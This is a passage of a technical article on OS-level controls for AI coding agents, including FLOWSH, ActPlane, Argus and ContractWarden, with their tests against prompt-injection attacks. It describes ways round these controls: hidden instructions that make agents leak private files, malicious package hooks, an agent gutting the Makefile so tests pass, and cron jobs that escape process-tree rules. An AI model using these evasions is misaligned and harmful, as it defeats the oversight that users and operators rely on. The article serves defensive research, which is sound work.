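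5. File changes go into a separate layer, so the real files stay as they were. When the command ends, FLOWSH checks each change against the final label. It applies the changes if all of them are allowed, and otherwise asks the user to accept or reject them together.
6. It stores the label with every file it changed and attaches it to the output that the agent receives.

The monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. It identifies a file by its inode, the file system's internal record of that file, so it can still identify the file when a process opens it under another name. If the monitor loses an event record because too many arrive at once, FLOWSH assumes the strictest possible label.

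Step 6 stops an attacker from splitting a leak across two commands. The first might copy a secret into `report.txt`, and the second might upload `report.txt`. FLOWSH stores a file's labels in its extended attributes, which are metadata that the file system keeps with the file. The second command therefore inherits the secret's label, even in a new session after a restart. Descendants can't remove the label, because FLOWSH discards any label they write and stores its own.

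When the proxy blocks a request, the program gets an error and the command keeps running. The agent then receives an approval number for that combination of label and destination, which it can include when it runs another command. The user decides whether to approve it before the new command starts. An approval lasts for one command and covers only data with that label. It's narrower than approving a host in Zed, because it no longer applies if the new command reads something that changes the label.

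### The label formula

For a command *c*, the label is:

```
ℓ(c) = ℓ_ctx ⊔ ℓ_arg ⊔ ℓ(f₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(fₘ) ⊔ ℓ(e₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(eₙ)
```

Here ℓ_ctx is the label of the agent's context. Some harnesses store untrusted text in variables to keep it out of the model's context, and ℓ_arg covers any variables the agent put into the command. The files *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are all those that the command or any descendant opened, and *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the servers they connected to.

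FLOWSH applies the same restrictions to the whole process tree, because its formula doesn't refer to individual processes. A file that one child opens can therefore restrict that child's parent and siblings from then on. Under attenuation, a process can lose rights when its parent starts it, while its siblings may keep theirs.

### An example with a private file and an untrusted site

Suppose the user works on a confidential project and asks the agent to compare it with a published paper. The agent runs `./compare.sh`, a script from the project, which starts three programs:

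```
coding agent
└── shell           ./compare.sh
    ├── grep        searches doc/design.md
    ├── curl        downloads a paper from papers.example
    └── python3     compares the two and contacts papers.example
```

The user and the research team may read `doc/design.md`, which is trusted. The website is untrusted and public. We assume that the script and the installed programs are trusted and public, and that the model has read only the user's request.

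| Step | Label before the step | Decision | Label after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shell opens the script | Trusted, everyone | No check needed | Trusted, everyone |
| `grep` opens the design file | Trusted, everyone | No check needed | Trusted, {user, research team} |
| `curl` requests the paper | Trusted, {user, research team} | Allow, because all input so far is trusted | Untrusted, {user, research team} |
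| `python3` contacts the site again | Untrusted, {user, research team} | Block, because the label is untrusted and the site isn't a permitted reader | Unchanged |
| The script's changes to `notes.txt` in the project reach the final check | Untrusted, {user, research team} | Allow, and store the label with the file | Unchanged |

FLOWSH treats the two requests to the same site differently because of what happened in between. After the download, the paper could have influenced the Python program, for instance through hidden instructions or by exploiting a bug in the program. FLOWSH can't determine whether this happened, so it assumes that it did.

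FLOWSH blocks the Python program even if it never opened the design file, since `grep` could have passed it the text through a pipe. Caper's report would not connect the two here.

The `curl` request also went out after `grep` had opened the design file, and FLOWSH didn't check whether the request contained confidential text. The protection depends on the script being trustworthy, as labeled.

### Fewer approval requests

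Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark and on 17 "knowledge tasks" of their own, such as planning a week from chat messages and comparing a private project with published research. The model GPT-6.2 Sol attempted every task three times with each system.

In the first test, each system asked for approval of any action it couldn't guarantee was safe. The table shows the share of runs that completed the task and the number of approval requests per completed task.

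| System | Knowledge tasks: completed | Knowledge tasks: requests | Terminal-Bench: completed | Terminal-Bench: requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0.0 | 1.9% | 0.0 |
| Labels in the harness only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

The permissive sandbox allows everything. The standard one follows Claude Code's settings, limiting writes to the project and network access to commonly used hosts. The strict one allows no writes and lets commands contact only package registries.

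FLOWSH's advantage over the first two sandboxes is large partly because they had to ask before every shell command, even one that only read a file. Codex and Claude Code's auto-allow mode don't do that, so their users would avoid fewer prompts by switching to FLOWSH than the table suggests. The system in the fourth row is a better comparison. It also tracks labels, but it can't observe what happens inside a command, so it treats all shell output as untrusted and confidential. On Terminal-Bench it completed as many runs as FLOWSH but asked over 20 times as often per completed task.

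The test used an ideal approver, which rejected every action that an attack had influenced and approved all the others. Real approvers are much worse, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. FLOWSH may help them by requesting approval less often. In 39 of 45 attacked runs, its first request was about the attack itself, so the approver hadn't already approved a series of harmless ones. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people make better decisions with FLOWSH's information about labels and effects.

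### Attacks without an approver

In the second test, no one was available to approve commands, so FLOWSH blocked whatever it would otherwise have asked about. The researchers hid hostile text in emails, web pages, GitHub issues and similar sources, and assumed that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote once it had read that text. This assumption is harsher than reality, since models often ignore such instructions, but it lets the test evaluate the shell rather than the model's judgment.

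| System | Attacks that succeeded | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Labels in the harness only | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

Every attack tried either to change a file that would run code later or to send private data to the attacker's server. FLOWSH's policies cover exactly these two cases, so the result mainly shows that the monitor and proxy enforce those policies reliably.

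With the standard sandbox, few attacks succeeded and the agent completed more knowledge tasks. But none of the attacks tried to upload data to GitHub, as the Nx script did, and GitHub is one of the sandbox's allowed hosts. Such an attack might well have got past the standard sandbox, whereas FLOWSH would have blocked the upload once the agent had read both the hostile text and the private data.

On the knowledge tasks, FLOWSH failed only when a task combined untrusted and confidential data. It completed all 24 runs of the other tasks, with or without an approver. Of the 27 runs that combined the two kinds of data, it completed 21 with an approver and six without. An agent that has to read strangers' text and private files in the same task will therefore still need someone to approve its requests.

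A shell command took 412 to 982 milliseconds with FLOWSH, compared with 61 to 78 in the permissive sandbox. Most of the extra time went into collecting file records and looking up labels. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer, which seems acceptable for most work, and used 17% to 55% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

### One label for every descendant

A single label for the whole process tree is simple and hard to evade, but it blocks some harmless actions. Suppose `make test` starts one program that tests a parser on sample files from the internet and another that reads a private customer list. If a third program then tries to download a public time-zone table, FLOWSH blocks the download, even though that program used neither the samples nor the list.

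FLOWSH also counts a file as read as soon as a program opens it. It checks file changes only at the end, so a log written before the command opened a confidential file still gets the confidential label. Kim and colleagues suggest recording the order of file accesses to fix the second problem.

These errors can spread from command to command because a label that is too strict stays with the file. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this label creep and warns that it can make an agent unusable unless labels can be relaxed safely and automatically. FLOWSH cannot relax labels automatically.

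*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tracks data more finely. It also runs each command in a sandbox before accepting its effects, but it tries to trace each piece of data to its source file. If a command copies a confidential inventory into a report, Tether treats the report as confidential and blocks its upload. The agent can still upload a status file copied from a public template, because that file remains public.

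Tether can't look inside a program either, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them. On two sets of recorded coding-agent runs, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The scope excludes runs that depend on things Tether can't trace, such as background services and database queries. These rates can't be compared directly with FLOWSH's because the tasks were different.

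Labels can also belong to individual processes, so that a child can read something sensitive without immediately restricting its siblings. But the system then has to track every pipe, socket and piece of shared memory through which the siblings might exchange data, and any it misses is a possible leak.

### LOMAC and Flume

Two older systems labeled individual processes in this way. One was LOMAC (Fraser, 2001), a Linux add-on with two levels of trust. System programs and settings were high, while users' files and everything from the network were low. LOMAC permanently demoted any high process that read low data. A low process couldn't change high files, even as root, and any children it started later were low too.

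LOMAC slowed a build of the Linux kernel by only 3.1% and needed no setup. Fraser reinstalled it on a colleague's workstation without the colleague's knowledge, and it went unnoticed for 11 days, though the colleague used the machine only lightly. The idea later became part of BSD systems, as DragonFly BSD's *mac_lomac* documentation shows.

But LOMAC assigned levels to files by location, and all of `/tmp` was low. A high process that read back its own temporary file would drop to the low level, so the compiler `gcc` couldn't work at the high level. LOMAC also did nothing to keep data secret, and it needed exceptions for programs that have to combine both levels, such as the system's logging service.

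*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) described Flume, which added secrecy labels. Each process had one label for secrecy and one for integrity, and a child got its parent's labels by default. A process's labels changed only when it requested the change. To read Bob's private file, a text editor first had to add Bob's mark to its secrecy label. After that, it couldn't send anything over the network unless a program that Bob trusted removed the mark.

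Flume required processes to request label changes explicitly because a label that rises automatically can itself leak information. Krohn and Tromer show in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* how cooperating processes can pass on a secret by encoding it in which of their labels rise.

| | LOMAC | Flume | FLOWSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shares a label | One process | One process | A command and all its descendants |
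| A new child's label | Its parent's current level | Its parent's labels, unless the parent chooses others | The command's shared label |
| When the label changes | When the process reads low data | When the process asks | When any descendant opens a file or connection with a stricter label |
| A file's label | Depends on its location | Fixed when the file is created, and stored with it | Updated with each change, and stored with it |
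| An action that breaks the rules | Refused | Refused | Blocked or held back until someone approves it |

Flume's approach suits software written to handle labels. Krohn and colleagues adapted a 91,000-line wiki program by changing about 1,000 lines and adding a security module of similar size. The adapted program was 34% to 43% slower. A confined process in Flume couldn't call `fork`, so an ordinary `make` would have needed changes too. A coding agent runs whatever tools a project uses, so automatic labels are much more practical despite the possible leak.

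### Ending every descendant with the command

FLOWSH terminates all of a command's processes when the command ends. Otherwise, a background server could keep a secret in memory and pass it to a later command without going through a labeled file or a monitored connection.

This makes some ordinary work impossible. In the Terminal-Bench test with an approver, 21 runs failed because the task needed a server, a virtual machine or another process to keep running after its command ended. The permissive sandbox completed 26 more runs than FLOWSH, a gap only slightly larger than those 21 failures. An agent can still start a database and run the tests within one command, but it can't keep a web server running while it looks at the result and then edits the page.

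A harness could perhaps let a background process keep its label and add that label to every command that contacts it. Kim and colleagues don't implement this. It would require monitoring communication between commands, and a long-running server's label would probably become stricter over time.

### A compromised package from a trusted registry

In the tests, package registries were trusted and public, and every other server was untrusted. This made it easier for FLOWSH to need few approvals, because agents install packages frequently, often into system directories, which only a command with a trusted label may change without approval.

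It also means that a malicious package starts out trusted. FLOWSH protects a user whose agent reads a hostile web page that recommends a bad package, because the page has already made the agent's context untrusted. It doesn't give the same protection to a user who simply asks for `axios` on the wrong day. With the test settings, and provided the command had read nothing untrusted, an install hook could do the following without approval:

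- It could write a new Git hook, which would later run outside the sandbox.
- It could read a trusted, confidential project file and send it to the attacker's server in a single request. Later requests would need approval, because the first connection makes the label untrusted.

Some protection would remain. FLOWSH treats files without a stored label as untrusted and readable only by the user, so a hook that opened one could no longer send anything out without approval. These files would probably include the user's SSH keys. FLOWSH would also end a remote-control program when the install command finished, unless the hook had arranged for it to restart.

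The researchers' attacks all began with hostile text that the model read, so the tests don't cover this case.

Users can label registries as untrusted instead. `npm install` could still write to the project, and every later command that used the package would carry the untrusted label. This would cause few problems in a public project, but in a confidential one, almost any test run would combine untrusted packages with private source code, and each network request would then need approval. Even the next `npm install` might need approval if npm opened both an installed package and a private file before contacting the registry.

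Labeling each package would be more precise than labeling the whole registry, but someone would still have to decide which packages to trust. Kim and colleagues chose the file labels for their knowledge tasks by hand, down to which team may read which directory. A developer with dozens of projects would have to do the same or accept the defaults, which treat the developer's own unlabeled source code as untrusted.

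## ActPlane: rules that follow the whole process tree

Many projects tell coding agents to run the tests before committing. FLOWSH's labels can't express that rule, because they record what a command has read, not whether the tests have passed since the last edit. A deny rule that matches command text isn't reliable either, because it misses a `git commit` inside a script such as `./release.sh`.

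*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks such rules in the Linux kernel, which handles every program start no matter which process requests it. The rules apply to the coding agent and all its descendants. A descendant can add rules for itself but can't remove those it inherited.

### What projects ask of their agents

Zheng and colleagues first studied the instruction files that projects write for coding agents, usually called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. They collected 84 of these files from 64 popular repositories in May 2026 and split them into 2,116 statements. About 64% of the statements told the agent to do or avoid something, and the rest described the project. Language models sorted the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

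| What a check would have to examine | Share of the 1,361 instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain a change before making it |
| The contents of files | 38% | Use `const` instead of `let` |
| A single action | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several actions or their order | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

The paper counts 83% of the instructions as visible to the system, but that figure includes instructions about file contents, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. ActPlane targets the remaining 607, or about 45%.

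Only a small share of instructions depend on several actions, but 81% of the repositories had at least one that does. These instructions are the hardest to turn into checks, because 95% of them leave out something the check needs. For example, "Run all the tests" doesn't specify the command. ActPlane therefore has a language model, which can be the coding agent itself, read the project and write the rule. The sample favored recent AI-agent projects, so the shares may differ in other repositories.

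### From a sentence to a check in the kernel

For the small C project in the `make test` example, the rule could look like this, adapted from one that the paper gives for a project in Go:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tests-before-commit:
  block exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "make" "test" exits 0
           since write "**/*.c"
    because "Run make test, then commit."
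```

- The source puts the label `AGENT` on any process that runs the program `claude`. Children inherit the label at fork. Labels also pass through files and connections, and they accumulate much as they do in FLOWSH.
- The operation is starting Git with the argument `commit`.
- The condition makes an exception if `make test` has succeeded since the last change to a C file. Programs report success with the exit code 0.
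- The response is `block`, and the text after `because` goes to the agent.

A compiler turns the rule into compact tables. A program with administrator rights then loads them into the kernel, together with an eBPF program that checks each relevant event. The kernel doesn't store a full history. It only has to remember whether the exception currently holds, as in this session:

| Event | Have the tests passed since the last change? | Result |
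|---|---|---|
| The agent edits `parser.c` | No | Allowed |
| `make test` fails | No | Allowed |
| The agent corrects `parser.c`, and `make test` succeeds | Yes | Allowed |
| The agent runs `./release.sh`, which writes a new version number to `version.c` | No | Allowed |
| The script starts `git commit` | No | Blocked |

The harness approved only `./release.sh`, but Git runs as a descendant of the agent and has the `AGENT` label, so the rule applies to it.

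An agent could get around the rule by editing the Makefile so that `make test` does nothing and succeeds. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a different program could do what Git does without matching a rule about `git`, although a rule about the files that program writes could still apply to it.

### Notify, block and kill

A rule can respond in three ways:

- `notify` lets the operation go ahead and tells the agent which rule it broke.
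- `block` refuses the operation before it happens. The process gets an error and can continue.
- `kill` ends the process after the operation.

Blocking uses the kernel's security hooks, the points at which Linux checks whether to allow an operation. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* explains that an eBPF program attached to one of these hooks can refuse an operation by returning an error. Only privileged users can attach such programs, according to Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*. The `block` response also requires this feature to be active in the kernel, and ActPlane's code documentation includes a check for it.

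Killing a process can be too late to prevent the damage. *Enforcement*, from the documentation for Tetragon (another eBPF security tool), warns that a kill signal sent during a write doesn't guarantee that the data stays out of the file. Similarly, killing a program that has just deleted a file doesn't bring the file back. Killing Git as it starts should still prevent a commit, since Git hasn't done anything yet.

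With any of these responses, a hook in Claude Code or Codex can pass the rule's reason to the model. An ordinary sandbox usually returns only a general error such as "operation not permitted", so the agent has to guess what went wrong.

To test the rule language, Zheng and colleagues had a Codex agent with GPT-5.5 translate all 607 instructions. Every translation compiled, only two needed a second attempt, and each cost less than three cents on average. About two thirds of the resulting clauses only notify, so most of these rules work as reminders. A rule that compiles can still be wrong. Two model agents cross-checked all the translations and people reviewed 100 of them, but the paper doesn't report how many errors they found.

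### What a descendant inherits

ActPlane assigns each process to a domain, which holds the rules for one part of the process tree. A child domain's rules are:

```
policy(child) = policy(parent) + local rules
```

In ActPlane, rules can only accumulate down a chain of processes, much as rights can only shrink under attenuation. By the same induction, a rule loaded for the agent applies to every process below it. For example, suppose the agent starts a sub-agent and adds a rule that the sub-agent may write only to `docs/`. The sub-agent and everything it starts must then follow both this rule and `tests-before-commit`, while the main agent can still write elsewhere.

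A new rule or label could weaken an inherited rule by making its `unless` exception apply. A checker in the kernel rejects such additions, along with any attempt to change or remove an inherited rule.

A rule's author can disable it and clear its labels, but only within the author's own domain and those below it. The agent can therefore withdraw a rule that it wrote for a sub-agent, but not one that it inherited. Labels otherwise stay in place. The paper suggests starting a fresh subprocess to get rid of unwanted labels, but doesn't explain how this would work given that children inherit them.

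Rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts give a stronger guarantee than rules the agent writes later. Whether a person or a model wrote the preloaded rules, the agent can't change them, even if a malicious web page takes control of it. But the same page could cause the agent to write weak rules for itself, or none. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) criticize ActPlane on this point in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. Zheng and colleagues accept the limit and describe the agent's own rules only as help for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes.

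### A test on 190 traces

Zheng and colleagues chose 38 of the instructions, from 15 repositories, and had a Codex agent write five traces for each. A trace is a record of a coding session, including file changes, commands and the user's prompts. Two of the five follow the instruction but come close to breaking it. The other three break it, one in a direct tool call, one in a script the agent writes and runs, and one inside a file that looks harmless from its entry point.

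For the systems that use written rules, Claude Opus 4.6 translated the instructions into rules without seeing the traces. The researchers then replayed the traces under five systems and let Qwen3.6-27B continue each session for up to five steps. A judge model decided whether the system had responded correctly. If the trace broke the rule, the system had to intervene and make the agent aware of the problem. Otherwise, it had to leave the agent alone.

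| System | Correct outcomes | Violations handled (of 114) | False alarms (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns for tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks labels between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

A system that never intervened would score 40%, because 76 of the 190 traces follow the rules. The three systems that check only tool calls therefore add little on these traces. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones, where the forbidden action happens in a subprocess. Overall, ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for those three.

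When ActPlane gave the agent no explanation, it still detected nearly as many violations (75%), but only 31% of the detections led to a correct outcome, compared with 98% when the agent received a reason. An agent that gets only an error may try the same thing another way or give up.

However, the full version produced 18 false alarms, while the version without explanations produced one. In 17 of the 18, the translated rule was too broad. Both versions used the same kernel checks, so the difference probably comes from what the agent was told. Under the judge's instructions, any visible warning about an allowed action counts as a false alarm, and a rule that only notifies produces no visible warning without explanations. Eighteen false alarms in 76 harmless traces is still a lot, although the traces were designed to provoke them.

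Zheng and colleagues then gave the translating model the evidence from the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to handle. After one revision of the rules, ActPlane handled 26 of them. These were the same cases used to revise the rules, though, and the paper doesn't report whether the revised rules raised more false alarms.

### How far to trust the judge and the traces

Under the judge's instructions, sending the agent a notice that identifies the violation counts as a success, even though a `notify` rule lets the action go ahead. A commit without tests could therefore count as a correct outcome. The 75.8% figure measures how often ActPlane responded appropriately, not how often it prevented harm.

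The same model was also both the tested agent and the judge. *AgentLTL* (2026), which measures whether agents follow procedures, uses a separate judge to avoid the bias of a model grading itself. *ParaAgent* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B agreed with human labels 76% to 89% of the time, but on a different task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judge models agree well with people on narrow checks of coding agents but struggle to follow all the actions in a long log.

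The judge in the ActPlane test had an easier task than that, because its input already included whether the trace broke the rule, so it only had to assess the system's response. The researchers reviewed 50 random verdicts and agreed with all of them, which suggests an error rate below about 6%. ActPlane scored 77.4% and ranked first again in a second run that used a DeepSeek model as both agent and judge.

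Generated traces can show whether a system detects a particular kind of violation, but not how often real agents commit code from inside a script. Two thirds of the violations in this test happen in scripts or hidden files, so ActPlane's lead would be smaller in a project where agents mostly call Git directly.

Two further tests used complete tasks. One used 21 coding tasks from the OctoBench benchmark, chosen because they included rules ActPlane could enforce. Scores for the user's requests rose by 9.9 points, but scores for compliance rose by only 2.8, which is surprising for a system meant to improve compliance.

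The other test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that include an unsafe request. Before the agent started each task, a model wrote the rules from the task description. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped it in 78 of these. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had acted safely without it. Some of the unsafe actions it missed took place inside a separate service, such as a database, where its hooks couldn't detect them.

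### Slowdown

ActPlane slowed a replay of 68 agent actions by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5% with 32 rules loaded. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rule matched during these measurements, so they don't include the time an agent spends responding to a message.

Starting a program took about 67 microseconds longer with 32 rules. That adds a third of a second to a build with 5,000 processes, whereas having a language model or a person judge each process would add hours.

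ActPlane slows programs much more when they mostly open files. In *ContractWarden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured it on tests that do little but open, read and close files, often hundreds of thousands of times. It slowed them by 33% to 61% in a virtual machine and by 137% to 179% on a physical machine. Cui and colleagues built a competing system, but their results are compatible with the lower figures, since a normal build spends much of its time computing.

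### Argus and ContractWarden

Kashyap and colleagues' Argus and Cui and colleagues' ContractWarden also use eBPF to limit an agent's whole process tree. They differ from ActPlane mainly in who chooses the limits.

| | ActPlane | Argus | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | A person or a model before the start, and the agent can add more | A model, based on the user's request, plus an administrator's list of allowed hosts and directories | A person, who confirms a model's proposal |
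| What happens at fork | The child gets its parent's rules and labels | The kernel adds the child to a watch list if its parent is on it | The child gets its parent's restrictions |
| Response to a forbidden action | A notice, an error or the end of the process | The end of that process and its descendants, while the agent continues | An error |
| Rules on the order of events | Yes | Only stricter network limits after reading a sensitive file | Only a network ban after reading a chosen file |

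Argus is meant to work without anyone having to write rules. If the user asks for a summary of `report.txt`, the agent and its descendants may read that file but may not delete it unless a second model, the auditor, finds that the task requires it. Argus takes permissions only from what the user typed, so text from web pages or other files can't add any. It pauses risky operations, such as network transmissions and changes outside the project, until it has a decision. Once a process has read a sensitive file, such as a private key, it can send data only to hosts named in the user's request, unless the auditor approves another.

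Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with four models and 126 attacks, most of them hidden in content that the agent read. Argus reduced the attacks' success rate from 97% to 39% for GPT-5.1 and from 8% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. Agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without it, probably because Argus ends only the offending process. But more than a third of the attacks still succeeded against two of the models, and with one model Argus raised an alert in 28% of the harmless runs. The auditor judges the unclear cases, so Argus's decisions aren't fixed in the way a written rule's are.

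ContractWarden depends more on the user, who chooses for each listed file or directory whether to allow access, deny it, or allow reading but forbid network use afterwards. ContractWarden then creates the task's process, but attaches and verifies the contract before letting the program start. If it attached the contract later, the program could already have started a child process without those limits.

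Cui and colleagues point out that inheritance at fork isn't enough to enforce the network ban, because a process could read a secret and pass it through a file or a pipe to a process that isn't its child. ContractWarden therefore passes the ban along with the data. It also checks every attempt to send data, since a program could open a connection first and read the secret afterwards. ActPlane lacked the check on sending when Cui and colleagues tested it.

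ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of its designers' 19 security tests. These tests show that the kernel enforces a given contract, but they don't measure whether people choose good contracts. Nobody has yet studied how well users classify their files or how soon they tire of doing it. Any file missing from the list is unprotected.

### Work that continues outside the process tree

Following descendants also fails if an agent arranges for an unrelated process to do the work. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it with cron, the Unix program that runs regular jobs. When cron starts the script an hour later, the new process is a descendant of cron, not of the agent.

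AgentLoupe stores a label with each file that the agent writes and transfers it to any process that later opens or runs the file. In a test, the labels linked a script's network connection to the model exchange that had produced the script. AgentLoupe records such links but doesn't block anything.

ActPlane's labels also pass through files, but its domains follow the process tree, so the agent's rules wouldn't cover a script that cron starts. Those rules would have to stop the agent from changing cron's schedule instead. Argus would pause that change because the schedule is outside the project, and ContractWarden would refuse it if the user had listed the schedule and denied access to it.
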